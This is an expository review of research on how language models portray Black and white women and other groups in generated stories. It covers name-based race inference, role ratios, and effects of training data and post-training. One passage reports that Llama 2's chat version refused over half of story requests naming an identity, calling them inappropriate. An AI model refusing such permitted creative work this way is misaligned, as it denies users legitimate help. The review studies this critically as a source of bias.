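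Ouyang and colleagues made their word lists with the same log-odds method as *Marked Personas*, but first had another model extract the adjectives describing the main character, along with details of the setting and culture. This avoids counting words that describe other characters, such as her mother. Two people checked 800 stories and judged about 86 per cent of the extracted details to be at least partly supported by the text. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) used a similar technique to compare ethnic groups, and its lists of the most common descriptions also suggested differences between them.

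In stories by Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, the words "diligent" and "market" were typical of working-class families, and "creative" and "garden" of wealthy ones. This resembles the contrast between hard-working Black heroines and artistic white ones. If models assume that a Black heroine is poor, that assumption may explain part of what looks like a racial difference in plots. Researchers could test this by stating both race and class in the prompt. If a wealthy Black heroine still had to overcome hardship while a wealthy white one took up painting, class couldn't explain the difference.

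Ouyang and colleagues also found that patterns in English didn't always carry over to other languages. For Llama 3.1, the gender pattern in English had little in common with the pattern in several others. Findings from English, including those of *Marked Personas*, may therefore not apply to stories in Portuguese, which wasn't among the eight languages tested.

A smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no gender differences. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary and generic plots rather than to fairness. A model that wrote the same story for every group would show no group differences, so it is useful to measure variety as well.

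### What the counts miss

Muthukumarana and colleagues checked whether word counts match what readers notice. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, each pair with one story for a daughter and one for a son, and agreed fairly well with each other. Their ratings of warmth matched the counts reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.67 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match). The correlation was only 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for problem-solving ability, even though the counting program excluded negated words, such as "brave" in "not brave".

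This is a serious problem for research on Black and white heroines, because much of the argument is about agency. A narrator may never call a heroine determined even though she quits her job, crosses an ocean and opens a shop, or may call another "strong" and "powerful" in every paragraph while other people decide what happens to her. The study compared stories for girls and boys, so the match might be better or worse for race, but researchers can't assume it is good.

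The same word can also have different meanings or associations in different stories. Ouyang and colleagues found "garden" to be typical both of girls' stories, where they group it with domestic words, and of wealthy families' stories, where they associate it with leisure. In Maya's story, a garden is a service to the neighbourhood. Two models in the 2024 picture study used "sapphire" distinctively for Black women, but someone has to read the sentence to tell whether the word refers to a gemstone, a colour or an old stereotype of the angry Black woman.

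A word can be distinctive without being a stereotype. "Braids" and "coily" were typical of Black women in *Marked Personas*, but many Black women do have braids or coily hair, and they would probably use these words to describe themselves more than white women would. A high z-score for "braids" may only reflect this real difference in hair. The same score for "resilience" is harder to excuse, because resilience isn't a physical trait.

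Fraser and Kiritchenko ran into this difficulty with their matched pictures. They were sure that race and gender shouldn't affect whether a model said someone was a doctor or a nurse, but less sure that its stories should be so alike that no reader could tell which picture had prompted them.

Counting words also can't detect what a story leaves out. In the scene where a crowd throws stones at Ana, a program would find "power" and "resistance" but miss that nobody comes to help her, because the passage contains no word for that.

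## Stories whose prompts never mention race

Most people who ask a chatbot for a story do not mention the main character's race. A pupil may ask for a story about a student who is good at science, and a parent may give only a child's name.

For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, one of the largest studies of such requests, Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 stories between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results don't describe the chatbots people use now.

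### Helpers and people who need help

Shieh and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios: 15 set at school, 15 at work, and 20 among friends, siblings or romantic partners. Each scenario has a neutral version and a version with unequal roles. For science class, the neutral prompt asks for a story about an American student who excels, and the unequal one asks for a story about an American star student who mentors a struggling student. In one work scenario, a doctor works an overtime shift in the neutral version and treats a patient in need in the unequal one. In one relationship scenario, two partners go on a date in the neutral version, and one of them pays the bill in the unequal one. Every prompt asks for 100 words or less, and each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times.

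The researchers call the character who helps, pays or gives instructions dominant, and the other character subordinate. These labels suit some scenarios better than others. Subordinate characters are seldom in charge, but they are not always badly off. They include a customer who tries to steal from a cashier and a client who depends on a social worker, but also a customer who buys insurance and a fan who inspires a musician's song.

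### How a first name becomes a number

About nine in ten of the responses identify characters by first name only, so Shieh and colleagues inferred race from first names. Most of their data came from Florida's voter register, which lists 27 million people along with the race each person reported. For each name, they calculated how likely its owner is to belong to each race:

likelihood of a race, given a name = p(name, race) / p(name)

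The likelihood is the probability that someone in the register has both that name and that race, divided by the probability that someone has that name. For example, if the register listed 200 people called Tasha and 140 of them were Black, the likelihood would be 140/200, or 0.7.

The method counts each Tasha as 0.7 of a Black character and divides the other 0.3 among the remaining races, rather than labelling her Black. Researchers call this fractional counting. Suppose a model writes about Tasha, Grace and Emma, and their names' Black likelihoods are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.05 (again invented). Together they count as 0.9 of a Black character, or 30 per cent of the three. A simpler rule that gave each name its most common race would label Grace and Emma white. Over thousands of stories, that rule would undercount Black people, because many of them have names that are also common among white people.

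Shieh and colleagues then calculated two ratios. The first measures omission, using only the neutral stories:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

If a group made up 6 per cent of characters and 12 per cent of the population, its ratio would be 0.5. The other measures who gets which role when the roles are unequal:

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

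If Black women were 9 per cent of the struggling students and 3 per cent of the star students, their subordination ratio would be 3. A ratio below 1 means the group is more common in the dominant role. Because the ratio compares shares, it can be high even for a group that is rare in both roles.

Common names can distort the subordination ratio. Some real Sarahs are Black, so a model that makes thousands of Sarahs star students will lower the ratio for Black women, even if no reader would think of those characters as Black. Shieh and colleagues therefore added the median racialized subordination ratio. They separate characters by gender, keep only names whose likelihood for a race is above a threshold, and calculate the ratio. They repeat this for every threshold from 1 to 100 per cent and take the median.

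The plain and threshold versions of the ratio can give opposite results. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, a later version of the study by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, reports a median plain ratio of 0.45 across the five models for Asian women at school. By that measure, they were mostly star students. The threshold ratio for ChatGPT 4 is 172.6, which means they were overwhelmingly struggling students. Common names such as Emily affect the plain ratio much more than names such as Mei do.

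### Black and white women in the stories

White characters made up 71.0 to 84.1 per cent of the characters in the neutral stories, depending on the model and setting. Their median representation ratio ranged from 1.25 at school to 1.34 at work, while the medians for minority groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. The name data account for a little of this imbalance, because about 64 per cent of people in the Florida register are white, compared with 59 per cent of the US population. Names drawn from the register at random would give white characters a ratio of about 1.08.

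Readers would notice even fewer Black characters than these low figures suggest. Names whose bearers are at least 60 per cent Black appear a few hundred times in the neutral stories, whereas Sarah appears 33,943 times. Nearly all of the fractional count of Black characters must therefore come from names shared more widely across racial groups. In Llama 2's 100,000 stories of both kinds, names above the 60 per cent mark appear 27 times, and 15 of those are Lizzie.

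In the stories with unequal roles, white women got the best roles in those set at school. All five models favoured them for the star student, with a median subordination ratio of 0.25, meaning their share of the star students was four times their share of the struggling ones. In stories about relationships their median was 0.73, which still favoured the dominant role, although PaLM 2 and ChatGPT 4 did not follow this pattern. In stories about work, women in general were more often subordinate, and white men were dominant in all five models.

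For Black women, individual names are more informative than the ratios. The table compares the most frequent women's names above the 60 per cent mark for Black people (Amari) and for white people (Sarah).

| Setting | Name | Neutral stories | Dominant role | Subordinate role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |
| School | Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| Work | Amari | 0 | 0 | 1 |
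| Work | Sarah | 8,731 | 6,822 | 5,193 |
| Relationships | Amari | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relationships | Sarah | 13,513 | 12,072 | 7,563 |

Amari is nearly always a star student, but PaLM 2 wrote all of those stories, so this is probably a quirk of one model. Other names differ in which role they usually get, though the counts are tiny for half a million stories. In the lists of each model's most frequent Black names, Aisha, Keisha, Nia and Tamika appear 34 times in the subordinate role and never in the dominant one, while Jada and Lizzie appear 29 times in the dominant role and 10 times in the subordinate one.

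The imbalance between subordinate and dominant roles is much larger for some other groups. Maria, the most frequent Latina name, appears 13,580 times as a struggling student and 364 times as a star. Jamal, the most frequent Black man's name, appears 154 times in the subordinate role at work and once in the dominant role. The study is therefore strong evidence that these models left Black women out, but much weaker evidence that they put Black women in subordinate roles.

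The study's best-known result combines the findings for Asian, Black, Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African characters. Shieh and colleagues calculated the threshold version of the ratio for each group across two genders, five models and three settings, which made 120 table cells. Characters were more often subordinate in 104 of these cells (87 per cent), compared with only one of the 30 cells for white characters.

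If race had nothing to do with the roles, about half the cells should show subordination, so 104 is far too many to attribute to chance. But each cell counts once, whether it is based on thousands of characters named Maria or a few named Keisha. In a published summary, Shieh and colleagues report harms to every non-dominant group they studied. For Black women, their data provide the strongest evidence for omission.

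### The stories about Jamal

The researchers' main examples of Black characters are stories about Jamal. In one by Claude 2.0, he is a father of three who has lost his job and can't feed his family. A social worker called Sara arranges grocery deliveries, free summer meals and a payment plan with the power company. When Jamal thanks her, she replies, "Helping people is my calling." Shieh and colleagues see Sara as a white saviour, a white character whose goodness is the focus of a story about someone else's trouble. They also note that Jamal does nothing to help himself.

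The prompt asked for a social worker who finds help for a client in need, so any client would probably have seemed helpless. The bias lies in how often the client is someone like Jamal and the social worker someone like Sara. The claim about white saviours also rests on less evidence than the counts of names. Two researchers coded 24 stories for stereotypes, initially agreed on 75 per cent of them, and settled the rest by discussion.

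Jamal is almost the opposite of Ana, a character in one of the Brazilian stories who gets through a stoning by a crowd without help. The prompts may explain part of the contrast. The Brazilian team asked for a story about a Black woman, which made her the heroine, and heroines usually overcome their troubles. Jamal is a secondary character in a story about a social worker. Resilience may therefore depend on the size of a character's part as well as on race, although the white heroines in the Brazilian studies also had large parts and seldom had to be resilient.

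### What a first name can and cannot show

Names carry racial signals. Shieh and colleagues cite earlier research that found hiring discrimination against applicants with distinctively African-American names. But readers in different places may associate the same name with different races. In the Florida data, Lizzie is 76 per cent Black, Pierre 68 per cent, Akira 62 per cent and Rohan 61 per cent. Many readers elsewhere would take Lizzie for white, Akira for Japanese and Rohan for Indian. The Florida figure for Pierre suits a ChatGPT 4 character of that name, a boy who has just arrived from Haiti, but it would be a poor guide to the race of a Pierre from Quebec.

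Shieh and colleagues chose the Florida register because its racial make-up was the closest to that of the whole country. They also considered using records of mortgage applicants, but 82 per cent of those applicants were white and only 4 per cent were Black, so using those records would have made the same stories seem to contain even fewer Black characters.

Fractional counting has a more basic problem that no register can solve: it assumes fictional Sarahs are Black as often as real ones. A model might never write a Black Sarah, or it might describe Sarah's dark skin and braids, which the method would miss because it uses only her name. The fractions are a reasonable way to estimate the make-up of a large group of real people, but they are little help in judging how a reader would picture a particular character.

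The models also used only 2,928 different first names across the 500,000 stories, while the Florida register has 447,170. With so few names, a single one can determine a result, as Amari does for Black women at school. Generating another 100,000 stories with the same models would do little to fix this, because they would mostly repeat the same names.

### Whether the prompts create the pattern

In every prompt with unequal roles, the dominant character comes first. A model that has already used Sarah needs a different name for the next character, and it might pick a less common one, which is more likely to be a minority name. The relationship stories can test this explanation, because their neutral versions also have two characters. Jamal appears 3 times in the 100,000 neutral relationship stories, but 36 times in the subordinate role in the 100,000 unequal ones. For Juan, the counts are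 4 and 965. The need for another name therefore explains little of the pattern.

The word "American" is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The neutral relationship prompts describe both characters as American, but the unequal prompts use the word only for the dominant one. A prompt about an American star student who mentors a struggling student might suggest that the struggling student comes from another country. This would help explain why Maria has just moved from Mexico in one story and why Priya, a new employee, must adjust to American work culture in another. The explanation is less convincing for Jamal, since nothing in his stories makes him a foreigner.

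In a follow-up, *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the original study, varied the country rather than testing this by moving the word or putting the struggling student first. They first searched the 2023 stories for characters with a stated nationality other than American. In the stories with unequal roles, they found 8,919 such characters in the subordinate role and 145 in the dominant one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1.

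No African nationality appeared in the dominant role. Of the characters from a group of eight countries that includes Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria, 57.5 per cent were patients of an American doctor. Italians made up 42 per cent of the foreign characters in the dominant role, and nearly all of them were teaching someone to cook Italian food.

The ratio of 61.5 is partly a product of the prompts, which called the dominant character American. A foreigner could hardly appear in that role except as an American with a second heritage, for example through an Italian grandmother. The ratio does not show what the models would have done if the prompts had left the character's nationality open.

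### A newer model and other countries

For the other half of their study, Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model newer than the original five. They replaced "American" with each of 195 countries, so the star student might come from Iran or the software developer from Canada. They collected 30 stories per prompt for 50 prompts per country, 292,500 in total.

Only 172 stories gave a character a nationality other than the one in the prompt. Of these, 21 were among the 1,500 stories about people from the United States, a rate of 1.4 per cent, compared with about 0.05 per cent for the rest. So the models were not simply favouring whichever nationality the prompt named, because a star student from Kenya would then often have had a foreign classmate to help. Something about the American setting has an effect. The higher American rate could reflect a stereotype of immigrants,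 or just that many stories about the United States have immigrants in them.

It is less clear whether the newer model is fairer. It put foreigners in the subordinate role less than half as often as the older model did, in 1.4 per cent of stories compared with about 3.6 per cent of the 250,000 stories from 2023 with unequal roles. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the change of model made little difference, but they compare the 1.4 per cent with 1.8 per cent, which is a share of all 500,000 older stories. Half of those came from neutral prompts, and they gave the newer model no neutral prompts. The wording had also changed from "American" to "from the United States", and results from one small model are weak evidence of progress.

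The newer stories also described people differently depending on their country. Nguyen and colleagues compared stories about people from the Group of 77, a United Nations bloc of mostly poorer countries, with stories about people from the rest of the world. Phrases such as "mango tree", "bustling market" and "eyes sparkling" were typical of the Group of 77 stories, while "final exam" and "semester end" were typical of the others. In one Ethiopian story about household chores, a woman called Saba fetches water from a well beneath "the vast African sky".

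Some of these differences are harmless, because mango trees do grow in many of those countries. The difference in exams is harder to explain, because the prompts asked for the same school scenes in every country and gave the model as much reason to mention an exam in a story about a Nigerian student as in one about a Canadian. The study compared nationalities, not Black and white people within a country, so it can't show how GPT-4.1 Nano would treat a Black American woman.

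Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of recent models, analysing more than 650,000 open-ended stories by 23 models in ten languages. They used stories because recent models score so well on standard bias tests that the tests now reveal little. The models' harmful stereotypes were usually specific to one language or cultural region, and the bias was stronger against groups that are prominent targets there. Results from American prompts and Florida names may therefore not apply everywhere.

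### Twelve South African names

McKenna and Tshuma's *Insidious by Design* supplied local names in its prompts. This avoids the shortage of Black women found in the American stories, because a character named Nompilo in the prompt will appear in the story. The Brazilian clustering study also supplied names, but its prompts stated the heroine's race as well.

The researchers collected 96 stories by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, as well as 16 answers about development, for a total of 112 responses. *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), a newspaper article about the results, reports that men got plans, ambitions and futures, while women got emotions, relationships and caring roles.

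That finding complicates the racial comparisons. If the chatbots generally focused on women's feelings and men's plans, gender would explain much of the contrast between Nompilo Tshuma's heartache and Schalk's career plan.

Comparing women with other women removes that problem. The relevant names are Nompilo Tshuma, the white-sounding Sioux McKenna, and the racially ambiguous Jo-Anne Mitchell. Grok's Nompilo had no career prospects, while characters called Jo-Anne mostly had an open future. This suggests that portrayals of women differ by race, and it is the study's most useful comparison for judging how chatbots portray Black and white women.

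This comparison is still weak evidence because the description of Jo-Anne sums up several stories, while the passage about Nompilo comes from one story by one chatbot. Grok might have given Jo-Anne an unhappy love affair too if the researchers had asked it again.

Two openings and four chatbots give eight stories for each woman, which is enough to detect only a very large difference. If seven of Jo-Anne's stories and only two of Nompilo's gave the woman a career, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 4 times in 100. If the numbers were six and two, it would do so about 13 times in 100, which is too often for a firm conclusion.

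McKenna and Tshuma found that using a logged-in account changed the result. Chatbots can draw on information saved from earlier conversations, so a user's history may affect a story as much as a character's name does. The study also used the researchers' own names, Nompilo Tshuma and Sioux McKenna. Both women have published under these names, so a chatbot might associate either one with a real person. It would have been safer to use several invented names for each group and start every conversation without a saved history.

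McKenna and Tshuma suggest that chatbots treat an ambiguous name as white, but Jo-Anne's stories could also be explained by the name being less ambiguous in the models' training data, much of which is British and American text, than it is in South Africa. If most people called Jo-Anne Mitchell in that text are white, the chatbots may have taken the name as a sign that she was white, even though South African readers would not. To separate these explanations, researchers could leave the character unnamed and see whether her story still resembled those of the white women.

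### Where the two designs agree and clash

Both studies suggest that the models treat white people as the default. When Shieh and colleagues left the names open, most of the characters had names typical of white people. When McKenna and Tshuma supplied a name that didn't clearly signal race, the stories resembled those with white-sounding names. In both studies, the stories also linked Black characters with money troubles, as in those about Jamal and many of those about South African characters with Black names. The studies used different countries, models and kinds of prompt, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar studies would be.

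The two studies disagree about women and education. In the 2023 stories, women were generally the star students, even in mathematics. One of the South African openings has a character collecting a school-leaving certificate, yet McKenna and Tshuma conclude that the stories mostly described women's feelings, while men were given plans for the future. The models may have changed between 2023 and 2025, but the studies also measured different things. Shieh and colleagues counted who was cast as the star student but did not measure characters' plans, so a woman could come top in mathematics and still spend the rest of the story worrying about her friends.

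The results for Black women are also hard to reconcile with the studies that state race in the prompt. The heroine who inspires her community is common in the Brazilian stories but not prominent in either of these studies. The five American models rarely wrote about a woman with a distinctively Black name, and Grok's Nompilo is simply unhappy. The South African story with a grandmother's teaching is about a man, Mthokozisi Sithole. This suggests that the "strong Black woman" may appear mainly when someone asks for a Black heroine, though the everyday scenes in these prompts also gave the models less opportunity to write such a character than an open request for a story would.

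A study could combine the strengths of both designs by supplying two women's names and leaving the roles open. The prompt might ask for a story about Nompilo and Jo-Anne, in which one is a star student who mentors the other. Researchers could reverse the order of the names in half the prompts, use many names for each group, and collect hundreds of stories for each pair. They would not have to infer race from names the model chose, and every story would contain a Black woman and a white woman. If Nompilo were the struggling student in far more than half of the stories, neither the order of the characters nor the word "American" could explain it.

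## Where the patterns come from: training text and later training

A language model might write about strong Black women because the text it learned from is full of them. It might also exaggerate, so that a plot common in human writing appears in nearly every story it writes. Another possible cause is the later training on people's ratings. If raters mark down insults to Black women and reward compliments, the model may learn to praise them all in much the same way.

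These explanations make different predictions about a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat version that developers make from it.

| Explanation | Base model's stories | Chat version's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The same racial pattern as the training text | Little change |
| Exaggeration | Slightly more regular than the training text | The commonest plots become commoner, flattering or not |
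| Trained praise | Insults as well as compliments | Insults disappear and flattering plots spread, even rare ones |

All three could be partly true. Some exaggeration comes from the temperature setting alone. Suppose a single early word decides whether a story is about hardship, and that word has a probability of 0.75. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability rises to 0.90. At 0.8, the temperature used in *Clustering Discourses*, it rises only to 0.80. So temperature probably can't turn a mild tendency into a near-universal one on its own.

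### Black women in web text

Copying from training text is a good explanation for why models leave Black women out. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) used word embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. They took 100 character traits, half very positive and half very negative, and measured whether each was closer to words for white or Black people, and to words for men or women. White men got 59 per cent of the traits, white women 30, Black men 6 and Black women 5. The shares depend on the text, and Black women got 23 per cent in embeddings built from Wikipedia. But the 5 per cent figure fits the open-ended American stories, in which distinctively Black names for women hardly appeared.

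The flattering portrayals of Black heroines are harder to trace to web text. When Charlesworth and colleagues adjusted the scales so that each group had a similar number of traits, 48 per cent of Black women's traits were positive, against 50 per cent of white women's. These figures do not suggest that web text is especially complimentary about Black women. Class made a much larger difference, with 78 per cent of rich women's traits positive, against 18 per cent of poor women's.

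However, the method could easily have missed the "strong Black woman" stereotype. It places each trait on one scale for race and another for gender, then combines the two, but intersectionality holds that this may not work. A trait that writers give to Black women but not to Black men or white women might not stand out on either scale.

### Novels by decade

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, tested whether training a model on fiction gives it the biases in that fiction. They collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 and further trained three models on each decade's novels separately, producing seven versions of each model. Each version completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times. GPT-4 then sorted the answers by the gender, race, religion or sexual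 orientation of the person described.

Llama 3 made 8 per cent of the chief executives women after training on novels from the 1950s, and 22 per cent after training on novels from the 2010s. The novels are the likely cause, since nothing else differed between the two versions. With only 50 answers from each version, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten, but Madhusudan and colleagues report consistent trends in all three models.

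The results for race are odder. Answers varied less by race than by gender or sexual orientation. When the sentence called for a mathematician, 28 per cent of Llama 3's answers after training on 1950s novels described a Black person and 20 per cent a white one. After training on 2010s novels, the figures were 6 and 10 per cent. Bestsellers of the 1950s are unlikely to have had more Black mathematicians than white ones. Markedness may explain the 1950s result, because writers seldom mention that a white character is white, and half of the 1950s answers fitted none of the study's racial categories. The three models were also already chat versions before they were trained on the novels, so their earlier training may account for some of the Black mathematicians.

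The study shows that novels can change who fills a role in a sentence, but a plot involves much more than that. To test whether models copy plots from novels, researchers would need to know how often human authors write about Black women overcoming hardship and white women finding themselves. None of the studies of Black and white heroines counted this, and the human texts in *Marked Personas* are short descriptions of people rather than stories.

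The answer would depend on which human fiction was used. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had models continue stories from *The New Yorker* and from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. Sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity made up 41 per cent of the human endings in *The New Yorker* and 23 per cent on StoryStar. The same chat model fell about 21 percentage points short of the *New Yorker* writers but only 6 points short of those on StoryStar. The choice could matter even more for Black heroines, because most authors in the bestseller collection are white. A collection of novels by Black women might well contain both more wise grandmothers and a wider range of heroines.

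### How a rare story becomes the usual one

A model can favour a plot that isn't common in its training text. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four recent models for a story 20,000 times, with no further instructions. Half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. The name appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

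The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for OLMo, one of the four models, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the patterns. They chose 11 typical words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse". At least one of the 11 appeared in 88 per cent of the generated stories. The words were rare in the web text. Of the 78,958 stories used in later training, only 3,053 contained any of them. The share was 3 per cent among the example answers the model learned to imitate, 8 per cent among the answers used to teach it preferences, and 11 per cent in the final stage.

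This is strong evidence against simple copying, at least for names and settings. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that later training steers models towards the safest material, because many of the other stories involved adult content or copyrighted characters, but they didn't test this. The grandmother with her wise sayings could have a similar origin. If so, counting grandmothers in published novels would explain little about her, and a few hundred stories in the later training data might matter more than thousands of books. Anyone could search the same public data for stories about Black women.

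Raters' tastes may also narrow the range of stories. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that people comparing answers tend to prefer text that feels familiar, and they argue that training on these choices makes models repetitive. A rater who has read about many resilient Black heroines might choose another one over a Black woman who is bored at a dinner party, without holding any view about race. Such choices would exaggerate an existing pattern, and they would affect white heroines too.

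Comparisons of base models with their chat versions suggest that later training makes stories less varied. *Narrative Flattening* followed one OLMo model through four stages of training. The base model's style varied from story to story about six times as much as human writers' did, while the fully trained version's varied only about half as much as human writers'. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety in stories that begin "Once upon a time", and the larger chat models generally varied least. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the same training method had different effects depending on the data, so the method is not solely responsible.

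Later training may contribute to plots about heroines who face hardship and fight injustice, even though it seems to make fiction calmer. When Li and colleagues labelled the emotion in each sentence of continuations of *New Yorker* stories, they found conflict in about 47 per cent of the base model's sentences, 20 per cent of the human writers' and 7.5 per cent of the fully trained model's. They did not label plot, and a model can narrate a struggle against poverty calmly.

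### Women doctors and male carpenters

The best-known sign of overcorrection concerns gender. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, asked GPT-3.5 for stories about a day in the life of people in 66 professions, half stereotypically male. Women were the main characters in 66 per cent of the stories. They made up 97 per cent of the doctors and at least 80 per cent of the lawyers, astronauts and research scientists. Carpenters, butchers and computer programmers were still mostly men, while most stereotypically female jobs went only to women.

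Spillner suggests that raters corrected the model's assumptions about doctors and lawyers, who often feature in discussions of sexism, but overlooked its assumptions about carpenters. Finkley and colleagues also think the reversal may reflect efforts to avoid bias. But Spillner adds that short stories published online may already contain many women doctors. OpenAI keeps its training data private, so outsiders can't check.

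Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a similar surplus of women in ten newer models. They asked each model for 75 story openings about each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. For comparison, they tested GPT-2 XL, which predates this kind of later training, and 82 per cent of its main characters were men. The difference is consistent with overcorrection, but GPT-2 XL is much smaller than the newer models and was trained on different text.

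Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male in each model's stories. All ten models' rankings were closer to people's stereotypes than to US employment figures, though often not by much. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Llama 3.2 3B, the same size of model that wrote the 2,100 Brazilian stories, tau was 0.70 with the stereotypes and 0.64 with the employment figures. A tau of 0.70 means that the rankings agree on about 85 per cent of pairs.

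So the models wrote about far more women, but their stories still reflected much the same assumptions about which jobs suit women. Similarly, raters may have removed the insults from portrayals of Black heroines but left the assumption that a Black woman's story must be about her race.

### Refusals, compliments and slurs

Safety training can also make a model refuse to write about named identities. When Devinney and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 2 for texts about "someone" or "a person", it refused 3.9 per cent of the time. When the prompt named an identity, it refused 55.4 per cent of the time, often on the grounds that the request was inappropriate. The rate ranged from 9.8 per cent for "a man" to 92.2 per cent for "a white Christian", and it was higher for white men and women than for Black ones. Refusals on this scale could bias a study of stories, because the prompts a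 model answers may be those for which it can write something safe and complimentary.

Llama 2's answers were "relentlessly positive" about identity, and the trans characters were often inspirational. We would expect this if models were trained to praise marked groups, with several groups receiving the same compliments. Such training would also explain why GPT-4 used "heritage" to describe Latino and Asian people as well as Black people in *Marked Personas*.

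The Swedish model GPT-SW3, which lacks this safety training, wrote more openly hostile stories. In some, other characters directed racial slurs at the main character. Devinney and colleagues also read stories about violence, leaving out those in which both people were explicitly of the same race. The main character was the attacker in 78 of 93 such stories about Black people and 60 of 93 about white people. But GPT-SW3's training text also differed, and included a Swedish forum with many slurs, so safety training may not explain the whole difference between the models.

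### Racial associations before and after later training

Models can describe Black people favorably and still have much worse associations with them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues asked models to describe African Americans. Separately, without mentioning race, they asked models to describe the writers of short texts in African American English. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained on human ratings, the adjectives most strongly linked to African Americans were all positive, but those most strongly linked to the dialect were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on ratings hides racism without removing it.

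Their results also pose a problem for the explanation that models learn this praise from training on human ratings. Two older models, RoBERTa and T5, had no such training, yet they too described African Americans more favourably than Americans had in any of a series of surveys that began in 1933. Training on ratings may strengthen the praise, but a model can evidently learn some of it from ordinary text.

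*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, between the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B. When asked whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or bad qualities, the base model gave biased answers 49.6 per cent of the time and the chat version 8.1 per cent. But the chat version was more biased when the task was to pair "black" and "white" with words from a list. It matched "black" with the bad words 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the base model. A neutral score would be 50 per cent.

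Sun and colleagues examined the internals of a smaller Llama 3 model and found that the chat version tended to treat "black" in these lists as a colour. They think its safety training takes effect only when the model identifies the subject as race. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the chat version's rate fell to 38.5 per cent. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the main result. If the model is treating the word as a colour, its answers may come partly from phrases like "black mood" and "blackmail" and may not reflect what it associates with Black people.

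A request for a story about "a Black woman" states her race explicitly, so on this account the chat version should be least likely to portray her negatively. The uniformly admirable heroines are consistent with that. The portrayals might be less flattering if the prompt conveyed the heroine's race only through her dialect.

### An experiment to separate the causes

No study of Black and white heroines can separate the three explanations, because none compared a base model with its chat version. *Clustering Discourses* could have made this comparison, since Meta publishes both versions of Llama 3.2. *Narrative Flattening* has the right design but doesn't measure race or gender, and *Aligned but Blind* measures race, but not in stories.

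To test where the patterns come from, researchers could take a model like OLMo, which has public versions from every stage of training, and have each version write stories about a Black woman, a white woman and a woman of unstated race, along with matching stories about men. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would give them the opening of a story to continue. They would give the chat version the same opening both as plain text and as a request, because otherwise a change in prompt format could look like an effect of training.

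People would write stories from the same openings the model was given, and the writers should include Black women. The researchers would also need a sample of stories from the model's training text, because newly commissioned fiction may differ from the stories it learned from. Readers who didn't know which stories people had written would record each heroine's plot, whether anyone helps her, and whether the portrait is flattering. With about 150 stories in each group, the experiment would detect a rise in hardship plots from 60 to 75 per cent about four times in five.

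Common but unflattering plots and rare but flattering ones would be the most informative. Suppose many training stories portrayed Black women as angry and few portrayed them as healers. If later training exaggerates the patterns in those stories, the chat version should write about more angry Black women. If it teaches the model to praise Black women, the chat version should stop writing about angry ones and write about more healers.

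Researchers could also examine the reward model, a program that many developers train on human ratings and then use to score a model's answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of continuations, 976 of them about race, with one continuation that states a stereotype and one that contradicts it. A version for fiction could pair a story about a resilient heroine with one about a tired heroine who asks for help, and present each pair once with a Black woman and once with a white woman. If the reward model scored the resilient heroine higher only when she was Black, that would suggest the ratings are one source of the pattern.

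## What such stories do to readers

Even very regular racial patterns in generated stories don't prove that the stories harm anyone. People who say the stories are harmful may mean that readers learn stereotypes from them, that they hurt the people they portray, or that people who write with AI end up telling a narrower range of stories. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a story could upset a Black woman without changing what anyone else thinks of her.

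No published experiment seems to measure how AI-written stories about Black and white women affect readers. Researchers who study generated stories usually assume an effect. Muthukumarana and colleagues write that the gender stereotypes in their generated bedtime stories "would have gradual effects on children", but they did not measure any. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) reports readers' judgments of 280 stories, but the readers were asked only about each story's quality and whether it showed the trait in the prompt. The best available evidence therefore comes from research on other kinds of text.

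### Whether people learn stereotypes from AI text

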